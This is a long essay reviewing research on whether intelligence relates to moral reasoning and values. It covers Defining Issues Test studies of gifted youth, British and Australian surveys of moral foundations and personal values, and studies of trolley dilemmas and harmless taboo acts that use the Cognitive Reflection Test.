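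Observations like Hollingworth's are hard to weigh, because an eight-year-old who talks articulately about evil is more memorable than one who worries about it silently. People who take a close interest in gifted children can also be badly wrong about them. Tourreix, Besançon and Gonthier (2023), in *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, mention a survey of a French Facebook group on giftedness in which 96% of respondents thought gifted children were more anxious than others, but a study of 584 gifted young people and 4,923 others found the gifted ones less anxious. Across 240 articles, Tourreix and colleagues found no stable profile of non-cognitive traits that sets gifted children apart. That should make us doubt any portrait of "the gifted child", though it doesn't rule out a difference in moral reasoning.

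Studies using the Defining Issues Test (DIT) find that gifted young people score higher. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995), in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability*, tested two independent groups of adolescents in the top 0.5% for ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 139 or more. Both groups outscored peers of average ability and first-year college students who were four or five years older. Derryberry, Wilson and Snyder (2005), in *Moral Judgment Developmental Differences between Gifted Youth and College Students*, compared 97 gifted young people with 140 college students, and the gifted group again scored higher.

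Even so, these teenagers didn't reach a morality that adults would find strange. A 14-year-old who reasons like a 19-year-old is unusual for their age, but might not be five years later.

Corcoran, O'Flaherty and colleagues (2019), in *Conceptualizing and measuring social and emotional learning*, combined 18 studies with 6,992 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 between DIT scores and academic ability. If that figure held for IQ across the whole population, people at IQ 130 would average about half a standard deviation above the mean in moral reasoning, and roughly 31% of them would still score below the mean. The correlation with IQ could well be higher. Many of the studies used college entrance tests or grades, and student samples include few people of low ability, which tends to shrink a correlation.

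So high ability is not enough for a high score, though it is harder to say whether it is necessary. Writers on giftedness often cite Darcia Narvaez's 1993 article *High achieving students and moral judgment* for the conclusion that unusually high scores require high academic ability but that such ability doesn't guarantee them. This would fit Kohlberg's idea of a ceiling. Mustafa, Fanaj and Melonashi take a similar view in their 2023 literature review, *Issues of Moral Development and Education in Gifted and Talented Youth*, but warn that there is little empirical research on gifted young people's moral development.

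To establish a ceiling, though, researchers would need to show that less able people never get very high scores. A modest correlation can easily produce the same pattern in a small sample. With a correlation of 0.24, only about 1% of people at IQ 85 would score more than 2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 6% at IQ 130. A study with 50 people at IQ 85 would probably find no one who scored that high. The DIT also requires the reading level of a 12- or 13-year-old, so a weak reader could score badly for reasons unrelated to morality.

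### Is it a vocabulary test?

Sanders and colleagues examined whether the DIT measures anything besides verbal intelligence, a question the psychologist David Lykken had raised. They compared several explanations for the gifted adolescents' high scores and attributed the scores to superior verbal ability. They also failed to confirm that the DIT is conceptually distinct from ordinary verbal tests, and advised researchers studying moral reasoning to measure verbal ability as well.

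Stephen Thoma, a collaborator of Rest's, and three colleagues replied in 1999. According to Corcoran and colleagues, Thoma's group argued that the DIT measures a kind of thinking, so it needn't relate strongly to the non-cognitive outcomes that Sanders and colleagues had used. They also reviewed the wider literature on the DIT and concluded that neither verbal ability nor political attitudes can account for all the information it provides. Thoma later added that a test of thinking ought to correlate with other tests of thinking, but not too closely. A correlation of 0.24 with academic ability supports his point, because two tests of the same thing would normally correlate much more strongly.

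I don't think these positions conflict as much as the exchange suggests.

The DIT could measure something beyond verbal ability in the general population even if the gifted adolescents scored higher on it entirely because of their verbal ability. Why they scored higher is what matters for the question of how intelligence affects people's morals, and Sanders and colleagues have the better case on that point.

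Their finding has two possible explanations. Gifted teenagers may just be better at understanding long sentences about society and rights. Or intelligence may improve moral thought through verbal ability, since people do much of their moral thinking in words. In that case, controlling for verbal ability would remove the effect the researchers were looking for. A non-verbal intelligence test could help separate the two explanations, and Corcoran and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Kirsi Tirri and Leila Pehkonen in which scores on Raven's test, a set of visual puzzles, did not predict DIT scores.

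### Stolen sweets

Beißert and Hasselhorn also used a non-verbal test, but with much younger children and much simpler moral problems. They thought Heinz's dilemma was remote from childhood because it involves a conflict between two moral claims, whereas children are more often torn between what they ought to do and what they want. They also distrusted samples from programmes for the gifted, because teachers usually nominate the children, and family background and hard work influence the teachers' choices.

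Researchers interviewed 129 German children aged between six and eight, 67 from gifted programmes and 62 from ordinary primary schools, and measured their IQs, which ranged from 82 to 145. Each child heard four stories, about refusing to share with a needy child, stealing sweets, hiding someone's property and picking on someone. The children said whether each act was okay and why, then how they would feel if they had done it and why.

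Every child said every act was wrong, but depending on the story, between an eighth and a quarter expected to feel good afterwards. Beißert and Hasselhorn gave the most points for moral motivation to children who expected to feel bad for a moral reason, such as the victim being hurt, and fewer to those who feared getting into trouble. This score had a correlation of 0.04 with IQ. A second score, for how strongly children expected to feel bad for moral reasons, had a correlation of −0.03 with IQ.

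These results favour the independence claim, at least for this age and these misdeeds. With about 125 children, however, a measured correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true one from about −0.14 to 0.21, so a strong relationship is unlikely but a weak one is possible. The scores also varied surprisingly little with age, as Beißert and Hasselhorn acknowledge, which raises some doubt about how well they measure development. Since nobody defended stealing sweets, the study can't show whether clever children disagree more than others about contentious questions.

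### Good reasons for either side

The largest problem with using the DIT here is that its score doesn't depend on the verdict. Two people who both put basic rights first can get identical scores even if one concludes that Heinz should steal the drug and the other that he shouldn't. Professional philosophers could all score near the top and still disagree about most cases. A high average among gifted adolescents is therefore evidence that they prefer a certain kind of justification, but it doesn't show whether their verdicts are closer together or further apart than other people's.

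The reasons that earn points are also not politically neutral. Someone who thinks respect for law and established institutions is the deepest moral consideration will rank stage 4 items first and get a low score, however carefully they have thought about it. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, quoted by Corcoran and colleagues, complains that Kohlberg's measure defined morality as justice while "denigrating authority, hierarchy, and tradition".

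In 1983 Nicholas Emler and two colleagues tested whether political views explained DIT scores. Students took the test as themselves and then again as they imagined an extreme conservative or a radical would answer. Right-wing and moderate students scored higher when they posed as radicals, which they shouldn't have been able to do if their own scores had reflected the most advanced reasoning they could manage. They seem to have understood the postconventional considerations well enough but normally given them less weight. A defender of the DIT can answer that recognising what a radical would say takes less understanding than reasoning that way.

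Estimates of the correlation between DIT scores and political outlook vary widely. Corcoran and colleagues report that Rest's group found correlations of 0.40 to 0.60 with political attitudes and choices. But when Corcoran and colleagues combined 14 studies with 12,814 participants, the correlation between DIT scores and conservatism was only −0.07. Part of the difference may come from what researchers asked. In 11 of the 14 studies, participants placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, and some people who call themselves conservative support liberal policies. Opinions on specific issues, such as free speech or the rights of suspects, are much closer to the subject matter of the postconventional items.

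If the lower figure is right, few gifted teenagers owe their high scores to left-wing views. If the higher figure is right for attitudes to rights and authority, the DIT partly measures moral opinions and scores one set of them as more mature. Questionnaires such as the Moral Foundations Questionnaire avoid that ranking by asking people directly how much they care about loyalty and authority as well as harm and fairness.

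## Two surveys of moral values, in Britain and Australia

Two surveys, of 1,320 adults in Britain and more than 15,000 in Australia, combined questionnaires about moral values with ability tests. In both countries, people who scored higher on the ability tests attached less importance to tradition and authority. The results for concern for others seem to conflict, because higher-scoring Britons rated it lower than other people did, while higher-scoring Australians valued it more.

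### Britain: lower ratings on all six foundations

The British survey relies on moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgments come mostly from quick intuitions about a few basic concerns. The revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire covers six of these concerns, or "foundations". Psychologists call care and equality the "individualizing" foundations because they protect individuals. Proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity are the "binding" foundations, which hold groups together.

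Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates, who carried out the survey, had reasons to prefer the revised questionnaire. In *Remapping the foundations of morality*, they found that 11,496 people's answers to the original version didn't fit the five foundations it was supposed to measure.

For their first study they recruited 802 people online, and about two weeks later 463 of them took tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning. In the second, 857 other people did everything in one session. The results were almost identical, so people who were tired or in a hurry on a particular day probably didn't produce them. Their abstract, reprinted in Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care's *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults* (2025), gives a figure for each group of foundations:

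| | Binding foundations | Individualizing foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (463 people) | −0.24 | −0.19 |
| Study 2 (857 people) | −0.25 | −0.18 |

We can read these figures roughly as correlations with general ability, though they come from a statistical model that tries to remove measurement error, and removing it usually makes a link look stronger. If the link with care and equality stayed the same up to an IQ of 130, people at that level would average just under 0.4 standard deviations below the mean on those concerns, and about 35% of them would still score above the mean.

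Dolan, Zakharin and Bates compared four predictions about how ability relates to moral foundations. The first was that the two are unrelated, and the second was that abler people endorse all the foundations more strongly. The third was that abler people endorse the individualizing foundations more strongly and the binding ones less strongly, which is roughly the popular picture of the enlightened intellectual. The fourth, which the researchers call the Morality Suppression Model, was that abler people endorse all the foundations less strongly, and both samples supported it.

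This is some evidence against the claim that intelligence strengthens people's existing moral leanings. Most people think caring for others is good, so if the claim were true, more intelligent people should have rated care higher.

Zakharin and Bates's explanation is that moral intuitions depend on fast emotional reactions, and abler people do more of the slow, unemotional thinking that weakens them. They also found that verbal ability was separately linked to low purity scores. They suggest, more speculatively, that this may be because articulate people are good at arguing their way out of norms that restrict them.

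But these studies show only that abler people gave lower ratings on a questionnaire. Nobody observed them having an intuition and then overruling it. It could also be that people with weak moral intuitions are drawn to intellectual pursuits and get better at the tests as a result.

### Australia: more self-direction, less tradition

The Australian survey used the Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Schwartz distinguishes ten goals that people in many cultures use to guide their lives:

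- **Openness to change:** self-direction (independence and creativity) and stimulation.
- **Concern for others:** benevolence (helping people) and universalism (understanding and tolerance).
- **Conservation:** security, tradition and conformity.
- **Self-interest:** power and achievement.
- **Pleasure:** hedonism, which falls between self-interest and openness to change.

Schwartz's questionnaire describes people with various goals and asks participants how similar each person is to them. *Cognitive Ability and Personal Values* (Anglim and Marty, 2024) analysed answers from 15,552 adults who completed it and took ability tests as part of a job application. More able applicants scored higher on self-direction, benevolence and universalism, and lower on security, tradition and conformity.

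Hedrih (2024), in *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds*, reports that all of these associations were weak and came mainly from crystallized intelligence (acquired knowledge and skills such as vocabulary). Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, was linked only with valuing security and tradition less. Kretzschmar and colleagues (2022) similarly found, in four samples of 193 to 330 people each, that fluid intelligence was unrelated to morally valued character traits apart from love of learning.

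These results don't fit well with the idea that analysis weakens moral intuitions. If abstract reasoning weakened them, fluid intelligence should show the stronger links. The results make more sense if people pick up some of their values from what they read and whom they study with, and abler people absorb more of those values. But vocabulary tests also partly measure schooling, so education could explain some of the pattern.

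### Why the surveys seem to disagree about concern for others

The most likely reason for the disagreement is a difference in scoring. Some people rate nearly everything as very important, while others give few high ratings. Researchers can use the ratings as they stand or subtract each person's average rating from each of their ratings. The second method, called centring, measures how important a value is to someone compared with their other values.

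Two invented people, Ruth and Sam, rate the six moral foundations from 1 to 5. Ruth's ratings average 4.2 and Sam's 3.3.

| Foundation | Ruth, raw | Sam, raw | Ruth, centred | Sam, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.6 | 4.2 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Equality | 4.2 | 3.6 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Proportionality | 4.4 | 3.6 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Loyalty | 4.2 | 3.0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Authority | 4.0 | 2.8 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
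| Purity | 3.8 | 2.6 | −0.4 | −0.7 |

Sam rates every foundation lower than Ruth does, including care, but he still rates care highest, and by a wider margin than she does. If more able people tend to answer like Sam, a researcher using raw ratings will report that they care less about others, while one using centred ratings will report that they care more.

Zakharin and Bates must have used raw ratings, because they found that higher ability went with lower scores on all six foundations. Each person's centred scores add up to zero, so if ability goes with lower centred scores on some foundations, it has to go with higher scores on others.

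Anglim and Marty's abstract doesn't mention centring, but centring is usual with Schwartz's questionnaires. GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends it for a shorter version of the questionnaire whenever researchers correlate values with other variables. The manual for the version used in Australia, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), specifies centring for some analyses and not for others. So scoring probably explains the conflict, but this is unconfirmed.

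Centring can have an effect this large. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, analysed a survey of 54,673 adults in 29 European countries. In the raw ratings, universalism correlated at 0.13 with feeling positive about oneself. When they centred the same answers, the correlation became −0.07.

The British figures can be roughly converted to relative ones if we assume that all six foundations vary about equally from person to person. Averaging the two studies, a person who is one standard deviation higher in ability rates the four binding foundations about 0.245 standard deviations lower and the two individualizing ones about 0.185 lower, an average drop of 0.225. Relative to that average, care and equality rise by 0.04 and the binding foundations fall by 0.02. So, like the abler Australians, who leaned toward benevolence, the abler Britons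 leaned toward care and equality relative to their other moral concerns, but only very slightly.

Abler Australians' relative preference for benevolence over tradition doesn't depend on the scoring either, because subtracting the same number from all of someone's ratings leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Whichever method Anglim and Marty used, abler applicants put benevolence further above tradition, or less far below it, than other applicants did.

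Which score is better depends on what we want to know. Schwartz argues for relative scores because people's behaviour depends on trade-offs between values. If Sam has to choose between protecting a stranger and being loyal to a friend, the large gap between his ratings for care and loyalty matters more than his low average. But if he is deciding whether to spend a free afternoon helping a neighbour, with no other moral concern at stake, his raw rating for care may be the better guide. The British survey suggests that more able people might be slightly less inclined to help in the second kind of case, though it didn't measure behaviour.

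Some evidence about behaviour goes the other way. PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* describes research in which men who scored one standard deviation higher on a cognitive test were 40% more likely to give to charity and 31% more likely to vote. Giving also depends on having money to spare, so it is an imperfect measure of how much someone cares.

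The Australians were applying for jobs, so they also had a reason to make a good impression. *Values assessment for personnel selection* (Anglim, Molloy and colleagues, 2022) compared 7,884 job applicants with 1,806 similar non-applicants. The applicants claimed to value universalism and benevolence more, so abler applicants may have been better at telling employers what they wanted to hear.

Embellishment doesn't explain the whole pattern. The applicants in the comparison also claimed to value conformity, security and tradition more, and self-direction much less. If abler people had only been better at embellishing in this way, they would have scored higher on conformity and lower on self-direction, but Anglim and Marty found the reverse. Flattering answers may still have inflated the scores for benevolence and universalism.

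### Do abler people just avoid the ends of the scale?

The differences in the British survey are small enough that people's habits in answering survey questions could produce them. If scores on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.7, then on the British figures someone with an IQ of 130 would average about a third of a point lower than a person of average ability on the binding foundations and about a quarter of a point lower on the individualizing ones. Answering "agree" instead of "strongly agree" to one binding question in three and one individualizing question in four could produce those gaps.

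Two habits could cause this. Abler people might avoid the ends of scales because they can think of exceptions to almost any general statement, or less able people might be readier to agree with whatever they are asked, which psychologists call acquiescence. Borg and Bardi cite a study of personality questionnaires answered by people with little formal education. The raw ratings didn't show the expected five traits, but the traits appeared clearly once the researchers removed each person's average from their ratings.

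Neither habit explains why verbal ability had a separate link with purity, since a general answering habit should affect every foundation. Borg and Bardi also doubt that a person's average rating reflects only answering style. In the European survey, people who rated values as more important on average had a stronger sense of direction in life (a correlation of 0.22) and more energy (0.17). They think these people may be more guided by values in general. If so, the lower ratings of abler Britons could mean that morality plays a somewhat smaller part in their lives. But the correlations might also arise because cheerful people give high ratings to everything.

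Researchers could separate these possibilities by asking about each value with two opposite statements. Someone who agrees with everything will agree both that tradition deserves respect and that it deserves none. Someone who avoids the ends of the scale will give mild answers to both, and someone who doesn't care about tradition will reject the first statement and accept the second.

Another approach is to make people choose between moral foundations. *Moral trade-offs reveal foundational representations* (2024) describes a test that does this, and reports that it works better than the usual questionnaire. But such a test measures only relative importance. It would show that Sam puts care first, but not that he rates every foundation lower than Ruth does.

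The way people answer survey questions can seriously distort measures of how extreme their views are. If abler people avoid the ends of scales, those with extreme views will look more moderate than they are. If less able people answer carelessly, abler people can look more extreme instead. A survey with both problems could show almost any difference between the two groups, whatever their real views.

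Even when people answer honestly, answers near the midpoint of a scale can be rare. If ratings for care follow a bell curve with an average of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 0.7, only about 4% of people would answer below 3. The British finding could therefore mean that abler people are less extreme, because their answers are closer to the midpoint, or that more of them hold the rare view that care isn't especially important.

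A low rating may not mean a lack of conviction either. Someone who is certain that only suffering matters might give low ratings to five of the six foundations. *Values in Context* (2024) compared people's moral foundations with their attitudes on four issues. Together with earlier research, the results suggest that foundations predict which side people take better than they predict whether people see the issue as a moral one.

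### Reflective people and the binding foundations

The evidence is more consistent on loyalty, authority and purity. Reynolds, Makhanova and colleagues (2020), in *Bound Together for God and Country*, compared moral foundations with scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test in four American samples. The correlations were as follows:

| Sample | How they measured foundations | Binding | Individualizing |
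|---|---|---|---|
| 139 online participants | Ratings | −0.32 | 0.11 |
| 151 online participants | Price for breaking a norm | −0.26 | −0.14 |
| 183 students | Ratings | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| 505 online participants | Ratings | −0.22 | −0.01 |

In all four samples, people who better resisted the tempting wrong answers put less weight on the binding foundations. None of the correlations with the individualizing foundations was statistically significant. Answering habits are therefore unlikely to explain the result, because a reluctance to tick the highest box should have lowered both sets of ratings.

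People in the second sample named prices instead of rating importance. They said how much money it would take for them to stick a pin into a child's hand, curse their parents to their face, or accept a blood transfusion from a child molester. The scale ran from doing it for nothing to refusing any amount. More reflective people tended to name lower prices for breaking the binding norms, so they were also less extreme about those norms, in the sense of being less absolute.

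Ståhl (2021), in *The amoral atheist?*, found the same link with the binding foundations among 2,062 Americans and Swedes, half of whom believed in God. He also asked participants how much the people around them in childhood had gone to religious services or made sacrifices for their religion. The Americans endorsed the binding foundations more than the Swedes did, and differences in this kind of upbringing explained about four times as much of the gap as differences in cognitive style.

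Reynolds and colleagues suggest that an unquestioning style is useful in small towns and close religious communities, where someone who challenges a shared norm can upset everyone they know. They admit that the influence could also run from religion and politics to moral values. Because the puzzles require some arithmetic, high scorers may be more able as well as more reflective.

It is much more doubtful that clear thinking also weakens concern about harm. Across eight studies, Patil and colleagues (2021) found no relationship between concern about harm and either reasoning ability or a deliberative style. Jaime Napier and Jamie Luguri compared people thinking abstractly with people thinking concretely, in an experiment described in PsyPost's *Abstract thinking increases focus on harm and fairness*. When they thought abstractly, both liberals and conservatives put more weight on the individualizing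 foundations and less on the binding ones.

So the low ratings for care and equality in Britain are the odd result. Zakharin and Bates replicated them, so they are probably not due to chance, but both studies used the same questionnaire, and any bias in it would have affected both. There is fairly good evidence that abler people care less about loyalty, authority and purity, but only weak evidence that they care less about others.

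That second difference may depend on where people have studied. PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college* (2026) describes research on parents who answered questions about obscenity, religious authority and strict discipline. Among those who had attended college, abler parents were much more likely to reject traditional norms, and more years of schooling strengthened the link. Perhaps people need education before they can use their ability to question tradition. Or perhaps abler students are quicker to adopt the views common at college, in which case they might become more traditional at a traditional college.

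Researchers at the Institute for Futures Studies in Sweden propose a third explanation. They think that moral arguments are gradually making the whole population more liberal, and that abler people change their minds sooner because they find the arguments easier to follow. If so, part of the difference between abler people and everyone else is temporary. A single survey can't distinguish people who are ahead of a general trend from people who will always disagree with their neighbours.

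### Whether abler people's values are more spread out

The main results of both surveys are about averages, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared the spread of moral foundations or Schwartz's values at different levels of ability. The research on parents comes closest. If ability moves people away from tradition only when they have been to college, the gap between parents with and without a college education should probably be wider among abler parents.

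The Australian sample is large enough to test whether people with very high IQs vary more in their moral views. If the applicants were typical of the population, about 350 of them would have IQs above 130. In a group that size, the standard error of a standard deviation is about 4% of its value, so a 20% wider spread of views would be easy to detect. Job applicants aren't typical, so the true number could be well above or below 350, but even half as many would be enough.

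The test would need values that people don't already rate near the top of the scale. If most people of ordinary ability give care a 4 or a 5, their ratings have little room to differ. A group with a lower average has more room, so its ratings could be more spread out even if its members disagreed no more than anyone else. Tradition and authority would be better choices than care, because their ratings leave more room in both directions.

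## Trolley problems and harmless taboos: ability against the habit of reflecting

The surveys in Britain and Australia asked people how much they value things in general, whereas in a sacrificial dilemma they have to choose. In the standard case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone stops it by killing one, for instance by pushing a man into its path. Approving of the killing is the consequentialist answer because it judges the act by its outcome, while rejecting it is the deontological answer because it puts the man's rights, or a duty not to kill, ahead of saving more lives.

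The American psychologist Joshua Greene explains the two answers with a dual-process theory, in which the thought of pushing the man sets off a quick emotional reaction that inclines people to refuse, while slower, deliberate reasoning about costs and benefits inclines them to approve. *Bright mind, moral mind?* (Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues, 2019) describes the 2001 study that launched the theory. Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains as they judged dilemmas and found that consequentialist judgments were associated with more activity in "cognitive" regions, and deontological ones with more in "emotional" regions.

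The philosopher Guy Kahane points out that this research is striking because it connects differences in how people think to differences in what they conclude. If Greene is right, people who reason more, or better, should give consequentialist answers more often. This is an unusually specific version of the convergence claim, because it predicts which moral theory able people will move toward.

### What a puzzle about cheese measures

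Researchers have mostly tested this prediction with the Cognitive Reflection Test, which originally had three puzzles. Many paid online participants already know them, so Ward and King reworded them in *Individual Differences in Reliance on Intuition Predict Harsher Moral Judgments*. In one of their versions, cheese and crackers together cost $2.20, the cheese costs $2.00 more than the crackers, and participants are asked what the crackers cost.

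The crackers cost 10 cents and the cheese $2.10. The answer that first comes to mind, 20 cents, is wrong because the cheese would then cost $2.20 and the whole snack $2.40.

To get this right, a person has to doubt their first answer, which is a matter of cognitive style, and then do a little algebra, which takes ability. Someone who writes "20 cents" may have lacked either, and you can't tell which from the score. Bostyn and colleagues cite a study of 376 people in which scores on the test correlated at 0.42 with general intelligence. So when high and low scorers answer a dilemma differently, the cause could be their habit of checking, their intelligence or both.

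The Cognitive Reflection Test may not need its tempting wrong answers to predict moral judgment. In *Why does the Cognitive Reflection Test (sometimes) predict utilitarian moral judgment*, Baron, Scott and colleagues (2015) found that similar logic and arithmetic problems without a tempting wrong answer can predict consequentialist judgment just as well. This casts doubt on the idea that high scorers feel the same pull to refuse as everyone else and then overrule it. Baron and colleagues suggest that any difference between intuitive and reflective people may be there from the start of the task.

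### Evidence that reflection favours the sacrifice

Paxton, Ungar and Greene reported in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (2012) that people gave more consequentialist answers if they had just taken the Cognitive Reflection Test. They also found that people who scored higher on the test were more consequentialist. That correlation was 0.39, which is large for this field, but it came from only 41 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6.

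Later studies with more people found much weaker correlations. Bostyn and colleagues report that one team found a correlation of 0.15 among 269 people and then 0.00 among 246, and that another found 0.08 among 316. Weighted by sample size, the three correlations average about 0.08. A team that repeated the experiment with 297 people did not find the original effect. Those who took the test first were, if anything, slightly less consequentialist.

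In two studies, Gouiran and Cova (2024), in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, also varied whether people did the puzzles before or after the dilemmas, and found no effect. They note that three puzzles may not put anyone in a more reflective mood, in which case the failed replications are weak evidence about the effects of reflection itself.

Asking people for their reasons is a more direct way to make them reflect. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes research in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms but not to consequences. This is nearly the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts.

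Another difficulty is that people can approve of a sacrifice for different reasons. One person thinks five lives outweigh one, while another doesn't much mind people getting hurt. The psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski devised a method called process dissociation, which uses pairs of dilemmas to distinguish these reasons. In one pair, a driver can avoid hitting a mother and her child only by swerving into an old woman in the first version, or into a group of schoolchildren in the second. Several of the schoolchildren would be hurt or killed. Someone who weighs outcomes will approve of swerving only in the first version, but a callous person may approve in both.

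The consequentialist score is the share of pointless harms a person rejects minus the share of useful harms they reject. Someone who rejects 9 out of 10 pointless harms and 4 out of 10 useful ones scores 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Someone who rejects 4 out of 10 of each scores zero, though both approved of the same number of useful harms. A separate deontological score is the share of useful harms rejected divided by 1 minus the consequentialist score. For the first person this is 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, so a person can score high on both.

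Nick Byrd and Paul Conway (2019) used this method and found that people who did well on arithmetic puzzles had stronger consequentialist tendencies, while people who did well on logical puzzles had stronger consequentialist and deontological tendencies. If that is right, reflection doesn't favor only one of the two kinds of moral judgment Greene describes.

Gouiran and Cova's data suggest that half of this result may come from participants who were callous or not reading carefully. Among 428 Americans, those who did better on a logic test also scored higher on both the deontological and consequentialist scales. But some participants had approved of more than three out of ten pointless harms, such as running over schoolchildren to spare a smaller number. When Gouiran and Cova removed them, the correlation between logic and deontological scores dropped from 0.25 to 0.01, while the correlation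 between logic and consequentialist scores only fell from 0.35 to 0.24.

In Gouiran and Cova's sample, scores on the arithmetic puzzles of the Cognitive Reflection Test did not correlate with the consequentialist score. Patil and colleagues' eight studies give Greene's side more support. People who performed better on a variety of reasoning tasks gave more consequentialist answers, though they were no less concerned about harm.

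### Intelligence measured separately

Bostyn and colleagues knew of no earlier test of whether intelligence itself is correlated with consequentialist judgment, so they ran three studies with 675 people in total.

| Study | Participants | Ability test | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 Belgian undergraduates | 45 logic problems in 12 minutes | Ten, with each option rated from 1 to 5 |
| 2 | 211 Belgian undergraduates | The same | Ten pairs, answered yes or no |
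| 3 | 254 North American online workers | Ten vocabulary questions | Ten, with each option rated from 1 to 5 |

Across the three studies, intelligence correlated at −0.02 with a preference for consequentialist judgment and at 0.04 with a preference for deontological judgment. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

A study can miss a link that exists, so Bostyn and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the results than another. They compared the hypothesis that intelligence and consequentialist judgment are unrelated with the hypothesis that they are positively correlated, with small correlations more likely than large ones. The results were 7.2 times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second.

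How confident this should make someone depends on what they thought beforehand. A person who considered the two hypotheses equally likely should now be about 88% confident that there is no link. A person who was 80% sure of a positive link should now be about 64% confident that there is none.

The factor also depends on how strong a link the second hypothesis predicts. When Bostyn and colleagues tried 36 combinations of assumptions, it ranged from 2.7 to almost 200, and the highest values came from assuming a strong link. Their results therefore count heavily against a strong tendency for clever people to be consequentialist, but much less against a slight one. A single sample of 675 people would narrow the correlation to between about −0.10 and 0.06. The three studies may have disagreed more than chance would explain, so the real range is probably wider. But even at 0.06, people with an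 IQ of 130 would be only about a tenth of a standard deviation more consequentialist than average.

Bostyn and colleagues argue that the hard part of a trolley problem is deciding whether the lives saved justify breaking several moral norms, knowing that others tend to distrust those who make the sacrifice. This is their reply to the possible objection that intelligence can't matter because anybody can see that five is more than one. Their reply seems right to me, though it leaves open whether intelligence helps with that decision.

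Bostyn and colleagues conclude that if deliberation does favour consequentialist answers, the motivation to think must be responsible, since ability isn't. They suggest that people who like thinking may just take longer, so their first emotional reaction has time to fade. But they reached this conclusion by elimination, without measuring motivation in these studies, and the association it is meant to explain has shrunk to almost nothing in some replications. The conclusion also fits poorly with Patil and colleagues' results, because performance on reasoning tasks presumably depends on ability as well as effort.

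Two of the three samples consisted of students, who vary little in ability, and ten vocabulary questions are a rough measure of intelligence. The dilemmas were hypothetical, with two options and known outcomes. Bostyn and colleagues acknowledge that real decisions, where people have to work out what is likely to happen, could demand more ability.

### Taboo acts that harm nobody

Psychologists often use a story in which an adult brother and sister enjoy kissing each other passionately when nobody is around. Most people condemn this. Jonathan Haidt argued that they do so because they feel immediate revulsion, and that they invent most of their reasons afterward. If he is right, reflective people should be better at defending their verdict but should reach the same one as everyone else.

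Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014), in *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?*, tested this by asking 572 Americans whether various acts would still be wrong in a country where everyone had long ago agreed that they were fine. People who say yes are treating the act as a moral wrong rather than as a breach of local custom.

| Act | Said it would still be wrong | Correlation with Cognitive Reflection Test |
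|---|---|---|
| Selling counterfeit concert tickets | 84.4% | 0.00 |
| A poor man taking cash from a rich man's wallet | 64.5% | −0.06 |
| Brother and sister kissing | 64.3% | −0.17 |
| Wearing pyjamas to work | 19.6% | −0.14 |

High scorers judged fraud as harshly as anyone else, and the small correlation for theft wasn't statistically significant. They were less likely to see a moral wrong in the kissing or the pyjamas, even after Royzman and colleagues controlled for age, sex and politics. Political liberals, by contrast, were less likely to call each of the four acts wrong everywhere. In a second study of 126 people, reflection again predicted views on the kissing after the researchers controlled for education and conservative views on sexual morality.

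Reflective people still didn't reach a common verdict on the siblings. Royzman and colleagues' figures imply that roughly 73% of people who got no puzzles right would call the kissing wrong everywhere, compared with about 52% of those who got all three right. Over the range in the study, then, more reflection went with more disagreement. It is possible that with more thought nearly everyone would come to accept the kissing, and that the high scorers are halfway to that point.

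Royzman and colleagues think reflective people are better at imagining away their own society's rules. This would explain why the pyjamas and the kissing look alike in the results, since a change of custom can remove any trouble pyjamas cause at work but can't refund people who bought fake tickets. A sceptic could say that the question about the other country is a small reasoning puzzle, and that some low scorers just ignored the part about everyone agreeing. Because the Cognitive Reflection Test also draws on intelligence, and the study didn't test intelligence separately, either explanation could reflect differences in ability as much as in thinking style.

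Ward and King asked people how far they trust their gut feelings. Earlier research had found this trait, called faith in intuition, to be unrelated to cognitive ability. In their first study, of 319 people, those with more faith in intuition were harsher about strange but arguably harmless acts (a correlation of 0.38) and somewhat harsher about clearly harmful ones (0.22). In the second study, only the link with the strange acts was significant. In a third, condemnation of the strange acts correlated at 0.40 with faith in intuition and at −0.44 with scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test.

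They also tested experimentally whether thinking makes the difference. Reflection made people more lenient by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Average condemnation fell from 4.35 to 3.76 when people had to consider who was harmed before judging, and from 3.82 to 3.36 in another study when they had to explain their reasons first. But the gap between people who trust their gut and people who don't stayed the same, and it was still there when everyone had to answer quickly. This suggests, as Baron and colleagues suspected of dilemmas, that less intuitive people don't start with the common reaction and then reason their way out of it, and many of them may never have had a strong reaction.

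### More consequentialist, or just more permissive?

These results could be read as more evidence that reflective people drift toward consequentialism, since a consequentialist has no objection to harmless taboo acts. Gouiran and Cova offer an interpretation less favorable to that theory, which is that reflective people may just condemn less of everything.

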